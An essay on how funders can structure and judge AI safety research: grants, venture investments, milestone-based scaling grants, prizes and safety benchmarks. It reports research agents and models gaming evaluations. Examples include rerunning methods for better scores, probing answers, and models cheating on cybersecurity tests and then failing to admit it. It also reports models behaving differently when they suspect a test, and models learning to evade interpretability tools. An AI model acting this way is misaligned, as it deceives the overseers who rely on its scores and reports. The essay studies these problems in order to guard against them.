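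The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and OpenAI's £5.6 million helped bring the total to £27 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average roughly £450,000.

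Most of the selection happened before anyone received money. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full proposals. About one applicant in thirteen passed both stages.

After that, the project pays monthly in arrears, so a team does the work before it receives the money. Each of the twelve payments a year is "subject to submission of milestone-based reporting", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A team must report on its milestones to be paid, but the guidance does not say that it must have reached them. Only the final report leads to an explicit check on whether the team achieved every agreed outcome, after it has spent the money.

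That leniency is probably right for a programme with such varied research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method that might make the results of AI training easier to predict, so they will have measurements to report. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are working on a theory of how rules and information could keep AI systems under control. They can describe what they tried in a monthly report, but it would be strange to stop their pay because they hadn't proved a theorem by a particular month.

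Payment in arrears also favours institutions that already have money. A team spending £37,500 a month that waits a month for each payment must cover about £75,000 before the first payment arrives. A university can usually do this, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. The institute can pay one instalment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

In February 2026 the institute told applicants that the programme's next round would open in the summer, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* repeated the plan. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes instead. The first 60 teams therefore face a financing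 risk that venture investors worry about, since a project can meet every agreed outcome and still have no next round of the programme to apply to.

### Buying shares in safety companies

The Alignment Project also offers successful applicants access to private investors. One of its backers is the Safe AI Fund, a venture fund started by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator. The fund invests for profit in young companies whose products are meant to make AI safer or more secure.

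The fund invests $100,000 in each company through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). The company gets the money immediately, and the fund gets shares when the company next sells stock to investors at an agreed price, usually in its seed round. The founders and the fund therefore don't have to agree on a valuation when the company may have only a prototype and a slide deck.

The agreement includes a $10 million cap, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. The cap limits the price the early investor pays if the company does well. Under the version Granted AI lists for the fund, $100,000 at that cap buys at least 1% of the company as it stands just before new investors put in their money.

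Suppose investors later value the company at $20 million and add $5 million, for a total of $25 million. The new investors own 20%, so the fund's 1% shrinks to 0.8%, worth $200,000. The fund has doubled its money because the cap let it buy at half the new price. If the investors had valued the company at only $4 million, below the cap, the fund would have paid the same price as they did and received $100,000 worth of shares. If the company closes without raising anything, the fund will probably lose its whole stake.

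A SAFE contains no milestones and no second payment. Other investors decide whether the company gets more money, and the fund helps it prepare to approach them. Ralston holds weekly office hours with each company, and the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* mentions introductions to larger venture firms. Ralston's *Accelerating Safely* says founders can expect help in making "something their customers want". Customers and later investors therefore do much of the judging that a grantmaker would otherwise do.

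Goodfire has gone much further along this path. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and sells tools for examining and changing them. In 2025, less than a year after its founding, it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times its February valuation (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*).

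Coefficient is also open to funding public-benefit corporations, which are companies whose directors have to consider a stated public purpose alongside profits. It offers to refer promising companies to investors it knows. It expects grants to companies to take longer and be more complicated than grants to nonprofits.

### Revenue as a measure of progress

Austin Chen, who runs Surplus, an incubator for software projects in AI safety and related fields, argued in 2026 that many kinds of company get more feedback from reality than research nonprofits do. A company has to make something people value enough to buy, whereas a nonprofit can survive for years if a few grantmakers think well of it. Chen made the same case for charging conference attendees, since their willingness to pay shows that they get something out of attending.

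Goodfire similarly writes that working on real models and applications gives it "empirical feedback". Its customers spend their own money and can leave without writing a report to justify their decision.

Coefficient warns founders that even in a for-profit company, "revenue won't necessarily track the impact you care about". In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston wants to make safety profitable but concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

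The companies he backs show where the line might fall, because in each case someone who pays for the product also suffers if it fails. Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from digital attacks, which are common enough for customers to notice whether the product works. The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, and insurers have a strong reason to judge ordinary losses correctly because they have to pay the claims. Lucid Computing lets organisations verify where in the world an AI model is running, which matters to companies that must follow rules about where their data goes.

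Customers learn much less about rare disasters than about common failures. A business that uses an AI system 10,000 times a month will see about ten failures a month if the system fails once in a thousand uses, so it can tell whether a safety product reduces them. If the system fails once in a million uses, the business can expect to wait about eight years for a single case. The business also has little reason to pay for protection against failures that would mostly harm other people, even if those people would want it.

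Ralston compares AI safety with aviation, where decades of work on safety made people willing to fly. Aviation is a good example of safety helping an industry grow, but it is weaker evidence that the market produces safety by itself, because regulators certify aircraft and investigators publish the causes of crashes. Coefficient Giving cites these regulators and investigators as the kind of safety institution that AI lacks.

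Goodfire reported that training guided by its interpretability tools had halved an AI model's hallucinations, or confident false statements. It also used the tools to find a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a medical model. Both results could bring in customers and suggest that the tools find something real, but neither establishes that the tools would expose a dangerous goal in a more capable system.

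Using interpretability tools in training may make models harder to interpret. If a tool detects a pattern inside a model that goes with false statements, and training penalises that pattern, the model can avoid the penalty by making fewer false statements or by making them through a pattern the tool doesn't recognise. In the online discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, one critic argued that the training pressure would act on whatever parts of the model people don't understand, and so train away their ability to interpret it. A customer can count false statements before and after training, but probably won't pay to find out whether the tool still works on a model that has learned to get around it.

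That objection is a prediction about what such training will do, and Goodfire's customers may never run into the problem. But Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* said in February that the company was beginning to put more effort into training. A safety funder would want someone to test the prediction before treating growing sales as evidence of progress.

OpenAI's interest gives some support to Chen's view. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's own AI had caused security breaches. A well-informed buyer with an urgent safety problem thought the technology might be worth billions. The price would also reflect what Goodfire could do for OpenAI's products, and perhaps the benefit of keeping its tools from competitors. Goodfire's February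 investors would make the same return whichever reason mattered most, but a philanthropist might regard the sale as a loss if other AI companies could no longer use the tools.

Chen's second reason for favouring companies is that newly rich safety nonprofits will need software and services and should pay fair prices for them. Such sales would be useful evidence about whether a tool saves researchers time. But the money would still come from philanthropists, and the nonprofits would be buying what helps with the research they already do, so a company could sell them excellent tools even if their research agendas were mistaken.

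A funder can treat revenue as evidence that a product works when the product deals with frequent failures that hurt the customer. For research on systems that don't exist yet, sales mostly show whether the team can support itself while it looks for a better answer.

### What releases the next payment

The amounts and conditions vary widely, and among the grants the largest one has conditions that are least concerned with research.

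| Form of funding | Amount | What the next payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | A successful application for seed money, which the team can make early if the work is going well |
| Project Tailwind, seed | $2 million to $20 million | A successful application for renewal or expansion, also possible before the money runs out |
| Resolution grant | $108 million, then up to $52 million | Success in hiring and the need for computing |
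| Foresight Institute tranches | Grants of $10,000 to over $300,000 | Progress, which the team reports against agreed milestones |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, monthly in arrears | Submission of a report based on milestones |
| Safe AI Fund | $100,000, once | Other investors' willingness to buy shares in the company |
| Later venture rounds, such as Goodfire's | $50 million, then $150 million | Investors' expectations of future profits or a high sale price |

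## Milestones that release the next payment

Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants funders to offer payments of more than $100 million that depend on research results. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he proposes spending the money on automated pipelines in which AI agents do much of the research. Funders can spend money faster on a pipeline than on a team that has to recruit people. Hobbhahn values that speed because he thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon, and he would like funders to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on safety over the next two or three years.

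### From $5 million to $127 million

In Hobbhahn's example, a team starts with a sketch of a pipeline and, ideally, some evidence that more money would make it produce more safety. The team and the funder agree on a scaling condition, which is the evidence that would justify spending more. The funder then pays $5 million for a year's work: $3 million for computing and $2 million for salaries and overheads.

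If the team meets the condition, the funder quickly pays another $14 million, of which $10 million goes into the pipeline, and the two sides agree on a new milestone. If the team meets that one too, the funder grants $108 million, including $100 million for the pipeline, perhaps only a few months after the previous payment.

The last step is adoption, which requires the team to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the method. The team can then help AI companies use the method, join one of those companies or build products around it. If extra money still buys extra safety, Hobbhahn would consider increasing the funding to as much as $1 billion.

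A funder that stops at the first gate has spent $5 million, or 4% of the possible $127 million, and one that stops at the second has spent $19 million, or 15%. These are cheap tests compared with the Resolution grant, where the funder committed two-thirds of the money at the start. But the remaining 85% depends on one decision, which the funder may have to make after a few months of results.

Hobbhahn wants funders to announce these grants publicly, because the people best placed to run such projects could start ordinary companies instead. Those people will want to know what they have to show to get the larger payments.

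### The scaling condition as a graph

Hobbhahn's default scaling condition is a graph that plots a reasonable proxy for safety against the money spent on the pipeline. His example of a proxy comes from interpretability, where researchers look for features, patterns inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. The pipeline would search a model for "egregiously misaligned" features, such as one for hiding mistakes from the user. Human experts would have to agree that the features were egregious, distinct and of high quality.

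The table gives invented results for three teams, counting the distinct features that experts have confirmed.

| Total spent on the pipeline | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| $0.8 million | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| $1.5 million | 29 | 30 | 17 |
| $3 million (first gate) | 56 | 55 | 19 |
| $4.5 million | 83 | 79 | stopped |
| $6.5 million | 119 | 100 | |
| $9 million | 163 | 114 | |
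| $13 million (second gate) | 233 | 123 | |

Team C found its first eight features for $50,000 each, but its last $1.5 million produced only two more, at $750,000 each, so the funder stops funding the team. Teams A and B are still finding features for about $60,000 or less each, so they get the $14 million.

For the second gate, Hobbhahn suggests asking for four more data points with little or no sign of diminishing returns. Team A passes because it found 70 features with its last $4 million, at about $57,000 each. Team B spent the same amount but found only nine, at about $440,000 each, so it fails.

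Even Team A's graph ends at $13 million, and the next payment would take its spending to $113 million. Team B's results looked just as good up to $3 million but got worse soon afterwards. A funder could limit the risk of a similar decline by paying the $100 million in tranches and checking the graph again at $25 million and $50 million.

A flattening line is also hard to interpret. Team B's pipeline may have reached the limits of its search methods, or it may have found nearly every bad feature in the model. The funder could test which is true by having someone plant features in the model and counting how many the pipeline recovers.

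Experts don't check each candidate any faster as the pipeline grows. At Team A's rate, $100 million would pay for about 1,750 more features. If experts confirm one candidate in five and spend two hours on each candidate, they will need 17,500 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. The team would be tempted to hand the checking to another AI system, and the pipeline might learn to produce candidates which that system approves even though experts would reject them.

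*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, contains a real graph of this kind. The researchers had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then worked for five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

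That is an impressive result for $18,000, but another $100 million could add almost nothing to it on the same graph. A team that wanted a large grant would need a harder problem or a proxy with more room to rise.

### Will the proxy be gamed?

Hobbhahn answers this objection with "Maybe". He thinks funders should look for more robust measures, but if teams game every measure, he would take that as good evidence for stopping the programme.

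This answer works only if the funder notices the cheating. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat, but the agents still found ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, the agents discovered that the most common answer was often the right one. They also trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

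The gains were also less certain outside the original test. The best method carried over to new mathematics and coding data, but another promising one failed on the coding data. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had set it up poorly, so the idea may still work at that scale. A funder deciding on $108 million would want to see a second attempt before paying.

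In Hobbhahn's example, the team has to show before the largest payment that a rising score still translates into safety. The graph can't show this, so somebody has to judge it from other evidence.

Stopping funding because a milestone was gamed can also be a mistake. A pipeline might find 50 dangerous features, with 180 trivial ones added to pad the count. The count would be wrong, but the method might still be worth funding under a better measure.

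### Other objections to scaling grants

One commenter questioned whether counting misaligned features makes sense. A well-behaved model has to recognise terrible behaviour to refuse to take part in it, so it presumably contains features for such behaviour too. The experts would therefore need evidence that a feature makes the model behave badly, for instance that the bad behaviour becomes more common when researchers strengthen the feature.

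The same commenter argued that $100 million is a substantial fraction of all the money available to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, so a team that does very well on the proxy should be solving a substantial fraction of the problem. A $108 million grant would have been nearly two-thirds of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, but it would be about a tenth of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026.

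The objection is right that the funder should compare the grant with other uses of the money. But its standard is too high unless the field's whole budget would remove all of the risk. If $1 billion of ordinary grants would remove 2% of the risk, a $108 million grant needs to remove about 0.2% to do as well.

Staged grants also take up grantmakers' time. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's post, one person thought funders could pay for scaling grants without taking anything from existing organisations. Another replied that Coefficient has too few people to allocate its money, so working on these grants would leave them less time for other work. A single $108 million decision takes less time per dollar than a hundred small grants, but the early $5 million tests need close attention, and most of them may fail.

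Another reader worried that separate organisations would each try to raise their own number, when they would do better to collaborate openly. Hobbhahn does require publication, but only after the last payment, and by then several teams might have spent millions on the same failed approach. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, offers a small piece of evidence on sharing. Five AI agents working to reduce flattery in a model closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's results, and 17.1% when they could not. The experiment ran each arrangement only once, so the difference could be luck. Still, a funder could require teams to share methods and failed attempts at every milestone without losing much.

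It is also unclear why an outside team should do this work, since AI companies have the best models and plenty of computing power. An independent team can compare models from several companies and publish results that embarrass them, but it would depend on those companies to adopt its findings.

A more basic objection is that money and better AI may not be what alignment research lacks. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. If the paper is right, many pipelines will level off early, and funders would learn this at Hobbhahn's first gate, after spending $5 million a team.

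Hobbhahn's examples show how early milestones favour work that is easy to measure. He thinks monitoring AI systems is among the best candidates, because one group of agents can attack a monitor while another improves it, and both can measure their progress. His own organisation, Apollo, does this research and is building a product around it, so it would be a natural applicant. He considers automating conceptual research more important but expects many grants for it to fail early, because current models are poor at it and progress is hard to grade. Such work might also help AI companies build more powerful systems. Hobbhahn says recipients should be willing to close a project that speeds up capabilities more than alignment, but the graph of money against safety would not show when that had happened.

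### What different milestones prove

A milestone can concern a team's inputs, its outputs, the results of a test, or adoption by somebody else.

| Milestone | Example | What it proves | How a team can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Hire ten researchers | The team can recruit and use the money | Lower its hiring standards |
| Output | Publish three papers or release a tool | The team finishes work | Split one finding into three papers, or choose easy problems |
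| Tested result | Find 15 of 20 planted faults | The method works under the conditions of the test | Tune the method to the test, or retry until it gets lucky |
| Adoption | An AI company runs the tool before each release | Someone outside the team considers it worth using | Count a free trial whose warnings nobody acts on |

Input milestones, like Resolution's hiring conditions, are easy to check but reveal little about the research. Adoption is more relevant to safety because an unused method can't protect anyone. But the team doesn't control whether a company adopts its method. A company may reject a good tool because it delays a product, or accept a weak one because it reassures customers.

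The right milestone depends on the size of the payment. To receive another $500,000, a new team may only need to have hired two good people and released working software. For $108 million, the funder needs tested results and could hold back part of the money until an AI company has tried the method on one of its own models. A funder of theoretical research has to rely on experts who read the papers and can explain what has changed.

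### Rewriting a vague milestone

Suppose a grant agreement contains this promise: "Within a year, the team will make substantial progress on detecting deception in AI models." The team could claim success after almost any year of work. A usable version might read:

> The team will give its finished detector, with a written description of how it works, to an outside evaluator by 1 December 2027. The evaluator will run it once on 40 AI models the team has never seen. The evaluator will have trained 20 of them to deceive users in several ways, and will have given the other 20 similar training without the deception. The team passes if the detector flags at least 15 of the deceptive models and at most two of the others, for no more than $5,000 per model. Any other result, or a late detector, counts as a failure. The evaluator will publish the result in either case.

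Planting the fault means the evaluator knows the right answer. A 2024 contest described in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* used the same idea, asking entrants to rediscover trojans, or hidden triggers, that the organisers had planted in image-recognition models. A detector could still pass this test and miss deception that nobody planted, so the funder needs a separate argument that planted deception is similar enough to the unplanted kind.

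Several of the other terms follow precautions that Chen and colleagues took in August 2026, when they had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models. The agents never saw the final test, a separate program did the scoring, and each agent had to describe its method before learning the result. The test must cover several kinds of deception because gains from improving a model on one benchmark did not carry over to new tests. The limit of one run guards against the most common form of cheating the researchers found, which was running the same method again in the hope of a better score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating among 1,601 methods.

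The number of models matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a good detector catches 80% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It would pass this test only 74% of the time, because results from just 40 models vary a lot by chance. A weaker detector that catches 60%, with the same false alarm rate, would pass 12% of the time. With 160 models and the same proportions required, the good detector would pass about 88% of the time and the weaker one less than 1%. The extra 120 models are probably worth paying for when $108 million depends on the result.

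Small tests can also miss harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear. All ten main methods they reported passed, although each made models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. An agreement that forbids a "significant" loss of ability should therefore state the smallest loss the test can detect.

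A hidden test becomes less useful each time someone acts on its results. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which methods to examine further, so they needed a different test to judge the chosen methods fairly. A funder that lets a failed team try again should likewise have the evaluator prepare new models, and should budget for that work.

### Paying after the work is finished

A funder can also wait for a result and then pay whoever produced it. *AI safety prizes*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner but anyone can easily verify a solution. The funder doesn't have to choose among applicants, and it can keep its money invested until it pays. If the investments grow quickly, the delay might more than double the sum available.

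The post presents devices for verifying how data centres use their computing power as the most promising case, because engineers can specify what such a device should do. It describes poor prospects for writing a detailed specification for a solution to alignment. One alternative is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees that someone has solved the problem. The prize would reward only the last step, so someone else would have to value the earlier ones.

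Even a precise score may not capture what a funder wants. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes in 2026 for estimating the average activity inside randomly generated neural networks. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* lists an exact measure of error, a fixed computing budget and a $100,000 prize pool. But the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) also describe discretionary awards of $10,000 and $20,000 for the methods that most improve the organisers' understanding. The organisers are less interested in carefully tuned constants and indecipherable code, although either might win on the leaderboard.

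Prizes can steer researchers toward whatever is easiest to check. Martian focused its $1 million interpretability prize on models that write computer code, partly because code is testable. That is a sensible place to start, but a funder worried about deception would still have to find out whether the winning methods work on deception.

Prizes also leave researchers without money while they work. Impact certificates are meant to solve this by bringing in investors, who pay for a project in return for a share of any prize it later wins. Suppose a researcher sells half of a project for $50,000, and a funder awards it a $200,000 prize for its results a year later. The investor receives $100,000, and the researcher keeps the rest. If no one awards a prize, the investor loses the $50,000.

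Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a website for funding charitable projects, set out to build a market in these certificates. In 2023 it sent $45,000 to projects through certificates and about $2 million through grants. Its staff found it hardest to recruit funders who would pay at the end, since most donors prefer to pay for future work. For a round in 2024, the staff persuaded several funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to consider buying results a year later.

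By 2026, Manifund had concluded that its small trials of impact markets "didn't pan out". According to its retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?*, the sums were too small to justify the complications, and few people had an investor's judgement. After launching its first round, it had nothing to do for six months while the projects ran. Manifund now suggests that charitable founders set up companies instead, so that early backers can buy ordinary shares and large funders can pay the company for good work. It still thinks impact markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale.

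Waiting a year gives the funder better evidence, because by then other researchers may have reproduced a finding, or an AI company may have tried the method and dropped it. But the funder still has to estimate how much safer the work will make systems that don't exist yet. In a discussion of retroactive funding on Astral Codex Ten, one participant said that a project's value still seemed to depend mostly on future impact rather than current results. They found it ludicrous to say the project was certainly worth $50,000, but fairly reasonable to give it a 5% chance of being worth $1 million, although the expected value is the same.

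Waiting longer would settle more of these questions, but Hobbhahn and others who expect powerful AI soon want the research finished before it arrives. Manifund's retrospective suggests that the final buyer of impact will probably be God or a well-behaved superintelligence. Until then, investors have to guess what a human funder will believe in a year or two. If that funder counts features or papers, investors will back the teams that are best at producing them.

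## Evidence that research is making AI safer

A funder has to decide which results count as progress, whether it pays before or after the work. Suppose a team says its training method makes AI models more honest, and shows that a model trained this way gives fewer false answers to a list of questions. The model may just know more facts, or it may have seen the questions before. The method may also stop working on a later model that is better at telling lies nobody can check. Testing for these problems could take longer than the grant lasts.

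A good measure would track safety rather than general capability (how well a model does at tasks of every kind). It would be hard for a team to raise without making AI safer. Good results on today's models would predict good behaviour in stronger ones. The measure would also show change within the life of a grant, which for a new team may be less than a year. These last two requirements are hard to meet together, because quick evidence has to come from existing models, while many funders worry most about future ones.

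### Safety scores that track capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models to find out how often safety benchmarks merely measure capability. They took the models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation across the twelve tests, so they used it as each model's capability score.

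Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. Where necessary, they reversed a benchmark's scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
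| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, for research on overseeing stronger systems | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get around safety training | −31.4% |
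| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with capability than capability tests did with one another on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. They listed grant applications among its causes, since researchers can appeal to funders by describing ordinary AI research in terms of safety.

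Sometimes the problem lies in the scoring formula. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For a model that is right with probability p and always states the same confidence c, the score is:

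**(p − c)² + p(1 − p)**

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 80% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is much worse. In the experiments, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while a formula based on the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

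A high correlation with capability means that stronger models tend to score better anyway, but a particular team's improvement may still have come from its method. The simplest way for a funder to check is to compare the same model with and without the method. If the method also changes capability, the funder can compare the result with other models at the new level. Suppose a team raises a truthfulness score from 60% to 72%, but models of similar capability average 70%. The team can credit its method with about two of the twelve points. Ren and colleagues warned that researchers tend to drop such controls in later work, but a funder can require them in the grant agreement.

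A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would have one too. The negative correlations are more informative, because if sycophancy gets worse as models grow, a team that reduces it in a strong model has probably achieved something that ordinary progress would not have. However, these correlations come from models released by 2024, so a funder would need to recalculate them for current models.

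### Benchmarks that disagree with each other

Even when a benchmark separates safety from capability, it can still be unclear what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety should rank the models similarly, but their rankings often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject.

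BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, ranked models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. Ren and colleagues had already found that scores on one version of BBQ correlated with capability, and criticised Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result. Two years later, BBQ-accuracy was often the only bias benchmark that companies reported when they released a model, according to Desai and colleagues.

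Tests of AI agents, which act by using software tools, have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 0.690. That beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

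Another formula, balanced accuracy, is harder to game. It averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, so the program that always answers "unsafe" gets only 0.5. But it still tracks capability, as the models' balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a general-knowledge test.

The same models looked safe on one agent benchmark and unsafe on another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it wrongly labeled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a model can appear safe because it is incompetent.

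Small samples make false discoveries easy. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge scores across seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Benchmark designers rarely guard against this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

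Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* describes many tests as brittle and easy to "train to". This makes benchmark scores less reliable as grant milestones, though they are attractive because they can change within days. Schmidt Sciences funds research on better tests. Until those exist, a funder could require several benchmarks in different formats and choose some of them only after the team has finished its work.

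### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model may act more honest or cooperative in tests than it would in use if it has learned that developers release models that seem safe. In that case, a good score shows that the model can behave well, but not that it will do so in use.

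Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in AISI's tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, voiced such suspicions in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, and earlier models in 1% to 3%. The tests differed, so these figures don't show an exact rate of increase. A model may also consider the possibility without believing it, or mention it and then act as it would have anyway.

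An ineffective safety method can look effective if the model starts to suspect tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the tests, the measured rate is 6%. A team then trains it further, until it suspects 90% of the tests. The measured rate falls to 2.8%, so a funder would see misbehaviour cut by more than half, although the model behaves exactly as before in real use.

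Apollo Research ran into this problem when it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model voiced so much awareness of being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by Ivanov in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. OpenAI also reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

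Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In November 2026, two researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and mentioned that they might be in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

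The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a trick. A funder therefore can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by assuming that every score is too high.

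The study also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. That is some evidence that tests still help to compare models, even when the scores are wrong. But the study covered only six models, and a team's training method might change whether a model suspects it is being tested as well as how it behaves. A funder could ask how often the model said it suspected a test before and after the training, and discount an improvement that comes with a large rise in that rate.

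More realistic tests help for a while. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. But OpenAI warns that an environment realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers can instead monitor models in real use, but a dangerous failure may be so rare that nobody sees one before the grant ends.

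Researchers can also read the text in which a model reasons about its next step, which is how they detect much of the awareness, but this source is getting worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A measure that works when a grant begins may therefore fail by the time the funder reviews the grant.

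The cheating that Wen and colleagues saw in their research agents is common. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. When asked, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong in less than half of cases, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI considered cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in safety research. A funder of automated research should have someone inspect the agents' records, not just their reports.

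### Searching for a planted objective

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what a test should find, as in the rewritten milestone on deception. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it.

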